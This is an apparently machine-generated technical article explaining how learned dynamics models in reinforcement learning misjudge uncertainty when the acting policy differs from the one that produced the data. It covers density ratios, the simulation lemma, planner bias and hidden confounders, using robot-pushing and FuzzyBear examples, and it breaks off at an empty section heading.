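# Predictive uncertainty in learned dynamics models under interventional distribution shift

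## Learned dynamics models and the uncertainty in their predictions

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to records of past behaviour, that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use such models to predict what an action will do before taking it. The predictions are rarely certain, because the environment may be partly random and the records cover only some of the situations and actions that matter. Many models therefore output a distribution over outcomes instead of a single guess, and a wider distribution means a less certain prediction.

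This uncertainty becomes harder to trust when behaviour changes. The records come from one way of choosing actions (the behaviour policy), but the agent uses the model to evaluate another (the deployment policy). Changing how actions are chosen is an intervention, and the resulting change in the data is an interventional distribution shift, whether or not the environment's response to each action also changes. A model whose stated uncertainty matched its errors on the old data may be far too confident or too cautious on the new data. Work on this problem draws on robotics, causal inference, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act to collect reward.

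### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot arm pushes a block across a table towards a target. At each time step t, the block is in a state s_t and the robot takes an action a_t. *Terminal Matters* (Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas, 2026), a study of robot motion planning, represents the state of a pushed object with three numbers, two for its position and one for its orientation. It represents the action with three more: which side the robot touches, how far off centre the contact is, and how far the robot pushes.

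A reward r_t scores each step. Here it could be minus the distance from the block to the target. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The discounted return adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight:

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …, with 0 < γ < 1

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The agent aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

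The transition distribution p(s′ | s, a) describes how the block responds to an action. It is the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. In a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting, earlier states and actions give no further information about s′ once s and a are known. The policy is separate from the transition distribution, so one can change the policy without changing the table, the block or the friction.

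Pushing shows why p has to be a distribution. In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017), an industrial robot repeated each push in a grid 100 times, as exactly as its sensors and motors allowed. Some pushes left the block in nearly the same place every time, others scattered it, and a few sent it to one of several distinct places. The noise was 10% to 40% of the expected motion, depending on where and at what angle the pusher made contact. The tracking cameras were precise enough that most of this noise probably came from the pushing itself.

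### Fitting a model to logged transitions

The robot has no access to p, only a log of N transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Zhong and colleagues collected their transitions from up to 1,000 random robot pushes per object.

The model p_θ is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Maximum likelihood selects the parameters that make the logged outcomes most probable, which amounts to minimising

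L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(s′_n | s_n, a_n), summed over n = 1, …, N

Suppose the network outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for one coordinate y of the next state, with mean μ and variance σ². Each transition then contributes, apart from a constant,

½ [ (y − μ)² / σ² + log σ² ]

Both μ and σ² depend on the state and the action, so the network can predict a wide spread for a glancing push and a narrow one for a square push. The first term of the loss penalises error, but less so where the predicted variance is large, and the logarithm penalises large variance directly. For a given state and action, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error there, so training moves the predicted variance towards that value. Zhong and colleagues found that the Gaussian loss typically needed more pushes than a squared-error loss to predict the average motion equally well, because the network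 had to learn the mean and the variance together.

The sum has one term for each push the behaviour policy made, so the loss does not directly constrain the network's output for a push the policy never made. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that the variance of such a network takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, and that this can disrupt planning. A small σ² for an unfamiliar push is therefore not evidence that the push's outcome is predictable.

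### Planning, and training on imagined data

Agents use a dynamics model in two ways. One is planning, in which the agent simulates many candidate action sequences and picks the one with the highest total predicted reward. In Chua and colleagues' method, the agent carries out only the first action of that sequence, observes the result and plans again.

The alternative is to train a policy inside the model. The policy chooses an action, the model supplies a next state, the policy chooses again, and the resulting rollout (a predicted trajectory) serves as practice data. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to maximise as

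J(π) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(H−1) r_{t+H−1} ]

where H is the length of the rollout and the average is over the model's transitions, not the real ones.

Learning a model can reduce the number of real interactions an agent needs. On a simulated running task, Chua and colleagues matched the final performance of two leading methods that learn without a model, using 8 times fewer real interactions than one and 125 times fewer than the other. But both uses of the model search for a high *predicted* return, so they tend to find actions whose return the model overestimates, and small errors can accumulate over a long rollout.

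### Physical states, latent states and video

The block's position and orientation are physical quantities. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call models that work on such measurements proprioceptive and distinguish them from latent dynamics models, which usually start from camera images. An encoder network compresses the images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and the dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. One model they tested turned images of 64 by 64 pixels into a latent state of 230 numbers. A single image may not show everything that matters, such as how fast the block is moving, so the latent state also has to summarise earlier images and actions.

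Other models predict the images themselves. Genie, from Google DeepMind, learned from unlabelled internet video to generate virtual scenes that a user can control. By contrast, MuZero, also from DeepMind, predicts rewards, values and good moves without ever reconstructing an image. Zidan and colleagues note that this was enough for superhuman play in Go and chess. Models that work on images or learned features are called world models.

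The choice between physical and latent states affects what a stated uncertainty means. If a physical-state model gives the block's position a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, we can check that against measured positions. A latent coordinate has no physical unit, so we can't check its uncertainty in the same way. The encoder may also have dropped details that determine where the block goes, in which case the latent prediction can be accurate but of little use. Berger and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates in latent models were informative about single steps but did not track the error that built up over long rollouts.

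### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that would remain even with a perfect model, given the model's inputs. The scatter over 100 repetitions of the same push is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, caused by limited data. If the log holds only three pushes near the block's corner, many models fit those three about equally well but predict different outcomes for a fourth.

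Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the information the model receives. If the table is slippery in patches and the model has no input for friction, the resulting scatter is aleatoric for that model, and data from more pushes will not remove it. Adding a friction sensor would make part of the scatter predictable.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two with the law of total variance. Let θ range over the models that remain plausible given the data. Then

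Var(y | s, a) = Var_θ( E[y | s, a, θ] ) + E_θ( Var(y | s, a, θ) )

The variance of the models' means is the epistemic part. The mean of the models' variances is the aleatoric part.

For example, five models trained for the same task predict how many centimetres a push will move the block. Their predictions have means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, each with a variance of 0.04.

- Aleatoric part: the average of the five variances, 0.04.
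- Epistemic part: the means average 1.0, and their squared deviations are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0. The sum divided by five is 0.004.
- Total: 0.044, of which about 91% is aleatoric.

The aleatoric standard deviation is 0.2 centimetres, or 20% of the expected motion, which is well within the range measured for real pushes. Collecting more data on this push would help little.

Now take a different push, for which the five means are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and each variance is 0.024. The epistemic part is 0.02 and the total is again 0.044. An agent that looked only at the total would treat the two pushes alike. But nearly half of the uncertainty about this one comes from ignorance, and more examples of it should shrink that half. (Five models are only a small sample of the plausible ones, and five models that share a mistake will agree with each other, so the epistemic figure is an estimate.)

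Epistemic uncertainty can depend on how hard the dynamics are to learn as well as on how much data is missing. Depeweg and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 random transitions from a small simulated system in which the agent is sent back to the start whenever it crosses one edge. Data were scarcest in one corner of the state space, but epistemic uncertainty peaked in another, next to the edge, where the jump made the dynamics harder to learn. When the model chose its own further training data, choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty.

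Both kinds of uncertainty matter to a working robot, at different stages. *Uncertainty Averse Pushing with Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2017) combined them in a planning penalty that rose with the predicted uncertainty from both sources. Zhong and colleagues planned using the learned noise in each push, which is mainly aleatoric. With 1,000 training pushes, their planner reached the goal more often than the planners they compared it with on every object tested. They also reported, without giving figures, that with fewer than about 400 pushes the best planner was one that avoided actions with high model uncertainty.

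### Seeing an action and setting it

So far p(s′ | s, a) has stood for the effect of an action, but it cannot always be read that way when it is estimated from logged data. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. p(slippery | sprinkler on) is the probability that the pavement is slippery on days when the sprinkler happened to be running. Those days cluster in certain seasons, and the season also affects the rain. p(slippery | do(sprinkler on)) is the probability that the pavement is slippery when somebody turns the sprinkler on, whatever the season. Judea Pearl's do operator marks a variable that someone sets from outside, which cuts its links to its usual causes. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) applies the same distinction to agents, where p(outcome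 | action) comes from watching another agent act and p(outcome | do(action)) describes what will follow from one's own action.

The two can differ by a lot. Suppose that half of the blocks are heavy and half are light, and that they look identical to the camera. A human operator can feel the weight, and pushes hard on 80% of the heavy blocks and 20% of the light ones. A hard push gets a heavy block to the target half the time and a light block 90% of the time. In the operator's log, 80% of the hard pushes were on heavy blocks, so

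p(success | hard) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

A robot that pushes every block hard meets heavy and light blocks equally often:

p(success | do(hard)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

A model fitted to the log without the weights will learn 0.58. A million more pushes by the same operator would shrink its epistemic uncertainty towards zero, but the estimate would stay at 0.58, which is the wrong value for the robot.

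The difference would vanish if the state included the block's weight, because among blocks of the same weight, the operator's reason for pushing hard doesn't affect the outcome. More generally, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that seeing an action and setting it give the same probabilities when the learner observes everything that the acting agent based its choices on. An agent that learns from its own exploration meets this condition, because it has access to the causes of its own actions. A coach who learns from watching a hockey player may not, because an injury that the coach cannot see could affect both whether the player shoots and whether the shot goes in. The random pushes of Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem, because nothing about the object influenced which push came next.

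The range of actions in the log also matters. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) lists three conditions under which an ordinary model learns the effects of actions from logged data: it receives the full state, no hidden factor drives both action and outcome, and there are enough data covering the relevant states and actions. Madapathi's experiments, all on small synthetic systems, test what happens when only the third condition fails. The training actions were random and set one variable at a time. When he tested one standard neural model on actions that set two variables at once, its average squared error three steps ahead rose from 0.013 to 0.023. The increase disappeared when he overwrote the two variables with their correct values by hand, so it came from how the network extrapolated to an unfamiliar kind of action.

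A robot that pushes a block may use a planner to compare a thousand candidate pushes. Some are close to pushes in the logged data and others are unlike any of them, but the learned model returns a mean and a variance for every one. The candidate with the highest predicted return may rank first because it would move the block well or because the model is wrong about it. The robot therefore needs a way to tell which predictions to rely on when its actions differ from those in the data.

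## How a change of policy changes what the model is asked

Once a planner starts choosing the pushes, the learned model receives a different mix of states and actions than it was trained on. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the general rule that a purely statistical model predicts accurately only while the experimental conditions stay the same, and an intervention changes those conditions.

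An interventional distribution shift can come from replacing the way any variable gets its value, though for an agent that variable is usually the action. Other authors use this phrase, or similar ones, to mean different things.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, study a problem with no agent in it. Their classifier has to recover two binary attributes, A and B, from the position of a point in the plane. In nearly all of the training data B simply equals A. B is also easier to read off the point, so the network can use it as a shortcut to A. When the researchers set B by a coin flip instead, accuracy in predicting A fell from 99.97% to 58.56%. (A equals 1 in 60% of cases, so always guessing 1 would have done about as well.)

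In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) apply interventions to the environment's own variables. Their example is a delivery rover that moves to a place with different friction or visibility.

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) do not count ordinary changes of policy, such as an agent learning a better one, as distributional shifts. They split a step of interaction into five components: the starting state, the observation, the execution of the policy, the transition and the reward. A shift occurs only when the rule behind at least one component changes, so a gap in the logged data does not count either. This definition suits tests of whether a policy still works when the environment changes. It is less useful for judging a model's predictions,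 because a model fitted only to gentle pushes has no data on hard ones, whether a learning algorithm or an engineer introduced them.

### Which part of the process changes

Suppose each push meets a new block, whose weight u the camera cannot see. The joint probability of everything in one step is a product of four factors:

d(s) · p(u | s) · π(a | s, u) · p(s′ | s, a, u)

The first factor, d(s), is the state occupancy, or how often the agent is in state s. The third is the policy, which reduces to π(a | s) if whoever is pushing cannot sense the weight. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) shows that, when there are no hidden common causes, changing a variable's conditional distribution, such as the policy, is equivalent to intervening on the rule that generates that variable.

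A policy shift changes the action factor but not the environment's response. If neither the old policy nor the new one depends on the weight, then p(s′ | s, a) stays the same, and a model that had learned it perfectly would still be perfect. The state occupancy also changes, because new actions lead to new states.

A change of policy can also expose confounding. The human operator who felt each block's weight had a policy π(a | s, u), and a robot that cannot feel it has to use some π(a | s). Again only the action factor has changed, and each block responds to each push as it always did. But the model never received u, so what it learned is an average over whichever blocks got a particular push:

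p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_u p(u | s, a) · p(s′ | s, a, u)

That average depends on who is pushing, so the success rate in the operator's log was wrong for a robot that pushes every block hard. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a physician's treatment decisions.

A mechanism shift changes the last factor, p(s′ | s, a, u). For example, if someone waxes the table, the same push sends the same block further. The shift would affect the old policy as well.

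If a model's average error rises after deployment but its error on each kind of push has not changed, a policy shift is enough to explain the rise. If its error on a familiar kind of push has risen, either the physics has changed or a hidden factor has stopped influencing the actions, and an engineer cannot tell which from the size of the error alone.

### How this differs from ordinary covariate shift

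Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of a predictor's inputs x changes while the outcome distribution p(y | x) stays fixed. A typical case is a diagnostic model that moves to a hospital with older patients. If x is the pair (s, a), a policy shift without confounding fits this definition exactly and the standard mathematics carries over, although in practice an agent's situation differs from the hospital's.

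The agent causes the shift and can reduce it by staying close to the logged behaviour, whereas the hospital cannot reduce the shift in its patients.

The size of the shift in actions is often known. If a program collected the data, it can report π_b(a | s), the probability it gave to each action, and the new policy can report π_t(a | s). *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021) notes that for interventions in general, the ratio between the new and old distributions is a known function if the variable's original conditional distribution is known from the design of the data collection. When the log comes from human operators, their action probabilities must be estimated.

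An agent's actions affect its later inputs, whereas a diagnosis does not affect which patient comes in next. Pushing a block to the right, for example, determines where the block will be for the next push. A small change in the policy can therefore grow into a large change in the states the agent visits.

The most damaging difference is that the agent searches, so its planner may pick an action because the model is wrong about it. In the hospital example, the model's errors about older patients are not what brings them to the hospital.

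### The density ratio

The density ratio measures how much more or less likely a state-action pair is under the deployment policy than in the training data. Write the probability of a transition under each policy, with b for behaviour and t for deployment, and no hidden factor:

P_b(s, a, s′) = d_b(s) · π_b(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

P_t(s, a, s′) = d_t(s) · π_t(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

Dividing the second by the first cancels the environment's response, which the two share:

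w(s, a) = [ d_t(s) / d_b(s) ] × [ π_t(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ]

So the ratio w is a state-occupancy ratio times an action-probability ratio. Mittal and Gupta (2026) prove this in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* for the case when the training data cover every state and action that the deployment policy reaches. Because of the cancellation, w does not depend on the outcome s′, so an agent can estimate it before seeing any outcomes of the new policy. For any error measure e(s, a), the average under the new policy equals the average of w · e over the old data.

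Take a robot that can push a block left (L) or right (R), always from the same position. The block either lands in a tray or misses it. The log contains L 95% of the time and R 5% of the time, and the model's probability of success is off by 0.01 for L and by 0.5 for R. The average error on the logged data is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345

and a test on held-out pushes from the same log would report this reassuring figure. A policy that always pushes right meets an average error of 0.5, more than 14 times as much. The model is the same in both cases.

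The starting position never varies, so the occupancy ratio is 1. The action ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20 for R and 0 / 0.95 = 0 for L. Reweighting the logged errors gives 0.95 × 0 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the model's average error under the new policy. But this estimate depends on few records, since only about 50 of every 1,000 logged pushes went right.

The occupancy ratio starts to matter at the second step. Suppose an episode has two pushes, and the first always moves the block in the direction of the push. Only 5% of the logged episodes have the block on the right at the second step, so that state has an occupancy ratio of 20. Pushing right again has an action ratio of 20, so the product of the two ratios is 400. About 25 of 10,000 logged episodes contain two pushes to the right.

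Ratios for whole trajectories grow even faster. In *SAMBO-RL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) write the ratio between training and real trajectories as a product over time steps. The product has two parts: policy shift, which compares the action probabilities, and model bias, which compares the learned transition probabilities with the real ones. An action ratio of 20 at each of five steps multiplies to 3.2 million. The state-action ratio at a single late step can be much smaller, because many histories may lead to the same state.

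Mittal and Gupta measured how a shift of this kind affects stated uncertainty, using a published world model that predicts image features and 192 recorded transitions from a real robot arm. They gave the model prediction sets, which are ranges of outcomes built to contain the true one 90% of the time, and set their size on a sample weighted towards small arm movements. On a sample weighted towards large movements, the sets contained the true outcome only 55% of the time. The model and the recorded outcomes were the same, but larger movements tended to have larger errors (the correlation was 0.80), and the second sample contained more large movements. Weighting the data by the density ratio brought coverage back to about 91%. This was a favourable test, because Mittal and Gupta resampled a fixed pool that already contained every action in the new mix and did not run a new policy on the robot.

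### From one-step errors to errors in the return

An agent cares about return, and one-step errors affect the return through the states they lead to. The result that connects the two is the simulation lemma. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, give an exact version, which they call the telescoping lemma. Let J_real(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π in the real environment and J_model(π) its expected return in the learned model p_θ, with the same reward function in both. Let V(s) be the real return that π would collect starting from s. Then

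J_model(π) − J_real(π) = γ · Σ_t γ^t · E[ g(s_t, a_t) ]

g(s, a) = E[ V(s′) under p_θ ] − E[ V(s′) under p ]

The quantity g measures, in units of return, how much the model's one-step prediction overstates the value of the next state. Errors that make no difference to later reward do not contribute to g.

The proof uses a series of hybrid worlds. In hybrid j, the first j transitions come from the learned model and all later ones from the real environment. Hybrid 0 is the real environment, and the hybrids approach the learned model as j grows. Hybrids j and j + 1 differ only in the transition out of s_j, and the difference in their returns is γ^(j+1) · E[ g(s_j, a_j) ]. When we sum these differences, the intermediate hybrids cancel, leaving the difference in return between the learned model and the real environment.

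The expectation on the right is over the states and actions that arise when the new policy π runs inside the learned model. The behaviour policy does not appear in the identity. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) uses the mirror image of this identity, which averages the errors over the states that π visits in the real environment and replaces V with the return that the model predicts from each state. Both versions are exact, but an agent can't evaluate either one using the model alone. In the first, it can generate the model's states freely but doesn't know the real V. In the second, it can compute the model's V but has to run π in the real environment to find out which states π visits.

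In the tray example, suppose that landing in the tray is worth 10, missing is worth 0, the episode then ends, and γ = 0.9. The model predicts a 0.61 chance of success for a left push, where the true chance is 0.60, and a 0.9 chance for a right push, where the true chance is 0.4. It overestimates the behaviour policy's return by 0.9 × 10 × 0.0345, or about 0.31. For the policy that always pushes right, it predicts a return of 8.1 when the real return is 3.6, an overestimate of 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.5. The real return from pushing left is 5.4.

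Textbook versions of the lemma replace g with a cruder quantity, the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) states the bound as

| J_real(π) − J_model(π) | ≤ 2γR / (1 − γ)² × ε

where rewards lie between −R and R, and ε is the average distance over the states and actions that π visits in the real environment. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1 the multiplier is 19,800. Returns can only lie between −100 and 100, so the bound becomes uninformative as soon as ε exceeds about 0.01. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) confirms that the original bound is loose and becomes vacuous at the discount factors people commonly use, and derives the tightest possible replacement. The bound is therefore a poor source of numbers. It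 is more useful for showing where accuracy matters.

*Memphis* (2026), a case study of a simulated task for AI agents, applies it in that spirit. Each simulator error counts in proportion to how often a given agent reaches the situation where it occurs, which is why the task was built from the tested model's own real-world attempt. An agent from another model family may depend more on details that nobody observed, and simulator errors would then affect its score more.

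*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes the worst case, in which a model can be 99% accurate on average but still fail on one crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

### Picking the highest prediction

The lemma takes the policy as given, but a planner chooses its actions based on the model's predictions, which adds a separate bias.

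Suppose 100 actions are all worth exactly the same, and the model's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. No single estimate is biased. The planner takes the action with the highest estimate, and the expected error of *that* estimate is the expected maximum of n = 100 standard normal draws:

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx ≈ 2.5

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. So the planner should expect to be disappointed by about 2.5 standard deviations. With three actions the figure is 0.85, with ten it is 1.54 and with a thousand 3.24. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect in the setting of business decisions, where people rank projects by their estimated value.

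When the actions are equally good, the only harm is that the chosen action's value is lower than predicted. The harm is greater if there is also a familiar action that is 2 units better than the other 100 and that the data cover well enough for the model to predict its value correctly. The planner chooses the familiar action only if all 100 errors stay below 2, which has a probability of 0.977^100, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, it picks an inferior action and loses 2 units. Choosing an action because the model overestimates its value is called model exploitation. Larger errors where data are scarce and many poorly covered actions to compare are enough to cause it, even without an adversary and even if the model is not optimistic on average.

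Independent errors distort the ranking of actions more than shared ones do. If the model overrated all 100 actions by the same amount, the ranking would still be perfect. Real models fall in between, since similar actions tend to have similar errors. Ariq and Ahmad tested how well a learned model ranks policies on two simulated locomotion tasks, with 45 trained policies for each. The rank correlation between predicted and real returns (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) was 0.96 for a running task and 0.80 for a walking task. They then used the model to pick the best policy from random pools. On the walking task, enlarging the pool from 8 policies to 32 raised the normalised regret from 0.047 to 0.083, as the selection argument predicts. On the running task, regret was tiny and fell further as the pool grew. Regret can therefore grow with the pool even when the model ranks policies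 well overall, though it did so on only one of these two tasks.

Those policies had been trained in the real simulator, not against the learned model. When Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for 500 further steps inside the frozen model, real returns dropped by 22 and 29 points on average. Predicted returns also dropped, by 5 and 17, whereas in the textbook case they rise as real returns fall. In one case, though, an engineer watching only the predicted return would have missed the problem, because it barely moved, from 372 to 373, while the real return fell from 329 to 150.

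*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their true ranking. If the candidates include every policy, even those whose behaviour changes over time, an imperfect model avoids exploitation only if its ranking of all policies matches the true one, or if all policies are equally good either in the model or in reality. The paper extends the result to large sets of fixed policies in environments with finitely many states and actions. These theorems guarantee that a misranked pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which large misrankings cannot occur.

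There is some reason to think a capable optimiser will find such errors. Dann and colleagues prove that searching for the policy on which the model and reality disagree most is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is a measure of one-step model error. Methods that find high reward can therefore also find large errors.

### Actions the data do not contain

The density ratio is usable only where its denominator is not zero. If the robot's log contained only left pushes, the ratio for a right push would be 1 / 0, which is undefined. The log would contain no errors on right pushes to reweight, and the only error available would be the 0.01 for left pushes. The log would be the same whether the model's predictions for right pushes were accurate or badly wrong.

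Partial support is a matter of degree. If the ratio never exceeds some number C, the average error under the new policy is at most C times the average error on the logged data. For the policy that always pushes right, C = 20, so the bound is 20 × 0.0345 = 0.69, and the actual average error is 0.5. If C were 10,000, the bound would be too loose to be useful for most purposes, even though support would formally exist. Theorists who study learning from fixed datasets require a limit on the ratio for every policy they consider, and call this condition concentrability.

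Continuous actions make the problem more common. A planner that outputs one exact push angle puts all its probability on that angle, while the random pushes in the log had zero probability of matching it exactly. The ratio is then undefined, even if the log contains many pushes within a degree of the chosen one. Reweighting therefore requires either adding some randomness to the planner or assuming that pushes at nearby angles have nearly the same outcome.

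An agent can avoid unsupported actions without knowing what they would do. Yu and colleagues discourage such actions by subtracting a penalty from the reward where the model's estimated error is high. Predicting the effects of these actions requires either new data from trying them or an assumption that links them to actions in the log. The assumption might be a law of physics, a symmetry between left and right, or just the way a particular neural network extrapolates. If the table is level and the block symmetrical, left pushes in the log are good evidence about right pushes. But if the table slopes, the symmetry assumption makes the model confidently predict the wrong outcome, and reweighting the left pushes won't reveal the error.

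## Hidden causes in the training data

A model can also be wrong about actions that its data cover well if a hidden factor influenced both the logged actions and their outcomes. For example, when a human operator pushed the blocks, each block's weight affected both how the operator pushed it and how it moved. A model trained on such a log may predict held-out records perfectly and still mispredict what happens when the agent acts.

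### FuzzyBear

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game called FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. It sees which one it has met, then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly and 0 for running away. Hugging every bear therefore gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

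The agent's model predicts the reward from the two actions alone, "visit" and "hug", and has no input for the bear. It is a partial model, meaning that it leaves out some of what the agent observes. Engineers build such models because predicting every intermediate image takes a lot of computation. MuZero's model is a well-known example.

Suppose the data come from an experienced agent that hugged mostly teddies and ran from mostly grizzlies. Nearly every logged hug earned a reward of 1, so the model learns that visiting the forest and hugging a bear yields nearly 1. In a second version of the game, the agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6. A planner that uses this model chooses the forest, where hugging every bear yields 0.25 on average and even perfect play yields only 0.5.

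The size of the error depends on who produced the data. If the agent hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies, then

p(teddy | hug) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the model's prediction for hugging is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. An agent that hugged at random would have produced the correct figure, 0.25. One that hugged 10% of the teddies and 90% of the grizzlies would have produced −0.35. In general,

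E[r | visit, hug] = Σ p(bear | hug) · r(bear, hug)

E[r | do(visit), do(hug)] = Σ p(bear) · r(bear, hug)

where both sums run over the two bears. The model learns the upper quantity and the planner needs the lower one. The better the behaviour policy was at choosing whom to hug, the more the model overrates hugging.

Rezende and colleagues also trained policies entirely inside learned models. In the training data, the agent stayed at home half the time and made the better choice on 90% of its forest visits. Over 50 runs, the ordinary partial model predicted a reward above 0.6 for the policy trained in it, but the policy earned less than 0.6.

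### Why the models agree

This kind of error does not show up as disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. Suppose the 90/10 log contains 10,000 hugs. The reward of a logged hug has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the average over 10,000 has a standard error of 0.0045. Five models fitted to random resamples of the log would all predict about 0.85. The true value is 0.25, more than 130 standard errors away. As in the pushing example, a larger log would only bring the models closer to each other.

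The aleatoric estimate is also wrong. The model learns a standard deviation of 0.45, but when the agent hugs every bear, only half of the hugs give a reward of 1 and the standard deviation is 0.75. A calibration test on held-out data would not reveal either error, because the model predicts that 90% of hugs give a reward of 1, and 90% of the hugs in the log do.

Reweighting by the density ratio also fails if it uses only what the model can see. The agent hugged on half of its visits, so every logged hug gets the same weight, 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the mix stays at nine teddies to one grizzly. But suppose the program had stored the probability it gave to its action each time, which was 0.9 for a hugged teddy and 0.1 for a hugged grizzly. Hugged teddies make up 45% of visits and hugged grizzlies 5%, so weighting each by one over its own probability gives

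0.45 × (1 / 0.9) × 1 + 0.05 × (1 / 0.1) × (−0.5) = 0.25

This is the right answer, and reaching it doesn't require a record of the bear in the log. However, an engineer has to refit the model for each new policy.

### The backdoor adjustment

The stored probability works because the bear can influence the action only through it. A variable z with this property is a backdoor variable. Among visits with the same z, the choice of action carries no further information about the bear, so one can compare actions fairly within each value of z and then average:

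p(y | do(a)) = Σ_z p(z) · p(y | z, a)

An ordinary model in effect weights by p(z | a) instead of p(z). The formula also requires that every action had some chance of occurring at every value of z. If the agent never took an action at some value of z, no adjustment can recover the reward for taking it there.

Finding a backdoor variable usually requires knowing how the data were generated. This is easier with an artificial agent because the designer can record any quantity that lies between the agent's internal state and its action. Rezende and colleagues suggest using the internal state, the action probabilities, or the agent's intended action, which random exploration sometimes replaces. The intended action is the easiest to model because it has few possible values.

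Their causally correct partial model adds z to the ordinary design and doesn't need to generate an image of the bear. At each step of a rollout, the model predicts z from the rollout so far, the policy picks an action, and the model uses z and the action to predict what follows.

For example, the 90/10 log could come from an agent that always intends the right action but picks at random 20% of the time. Half of the random picks match its intention, so it takes the wrong action 10% of the time. It intends to hug on half of its visits. The reward for a hug is 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run, so the adjusted value of a hug is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

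### Fixing the actions or changing the policy

The figure of 0.25 is correct for an agent that commits to hugging before it sees the bear. Committing to run gives a reward of 0. But a real agent sees the bear first and can get 0.5 by hugging only teddies, so a planner that compares fixed action sequences undervalues the forest. If staying at home gave 0.4, such a planner would stay at home and get 0.1 less per game than it could in the forest.

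The remedy is to intervene on the policy instead of on the individual actions. The planner replaces the old rule for turning z into an action with a new rule ψ(a | z), whose value is

Σ_z p(z) · Σ_a ψ(a | z) · E[r | z, a]

In the example, the rule "do what was intended" has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is the true value of the best forest policy, so the planner correctly chooses home, which is worth 0.6.

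This depends on how much z reveals. If the agent's intentions were right only 90% of the time, following them would be worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, and the planner would underrate the best policy. The error is fairly harmless because the agent can still obtain the 0.425. If the intentions were mostly wrong, the planner could do the opposite. The model cannot evaluate a policy that depends on information other than the starting state, the actions and z until the agent collects new data and the engineer retrains the model. The correction also does not cover changes in the environment itself.

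A model that predicts each observation and feeds it back in needs no adjustment. It would predict the bear first and then the reward given the bear. Rezende and colleagues prove that such a model, if perfectly trained, makes correct predictions for any setting of the actions. Ordinary partial models are also correct in deterministic environments, where the actions determine everything in between.

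The bias appeared in larger tasks too. In a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, tree search earned noticeably less reward with the ordinary partial model than with the corrected one, although both learned from the same agent's games. In a 3D maze that places food at random on the left or right, the corrected model's rollouts contained food about half the time, which is the correct rate, while the ordinary model's rollouts contained it too often. The bias harmed MuZero's search less than expected. Its value estimate for the first action is unbiased, because the model starts from all the information the agent had when it chose that action, and this partly offsets the biased estimates deeper in the search.

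### A good action that looks bad

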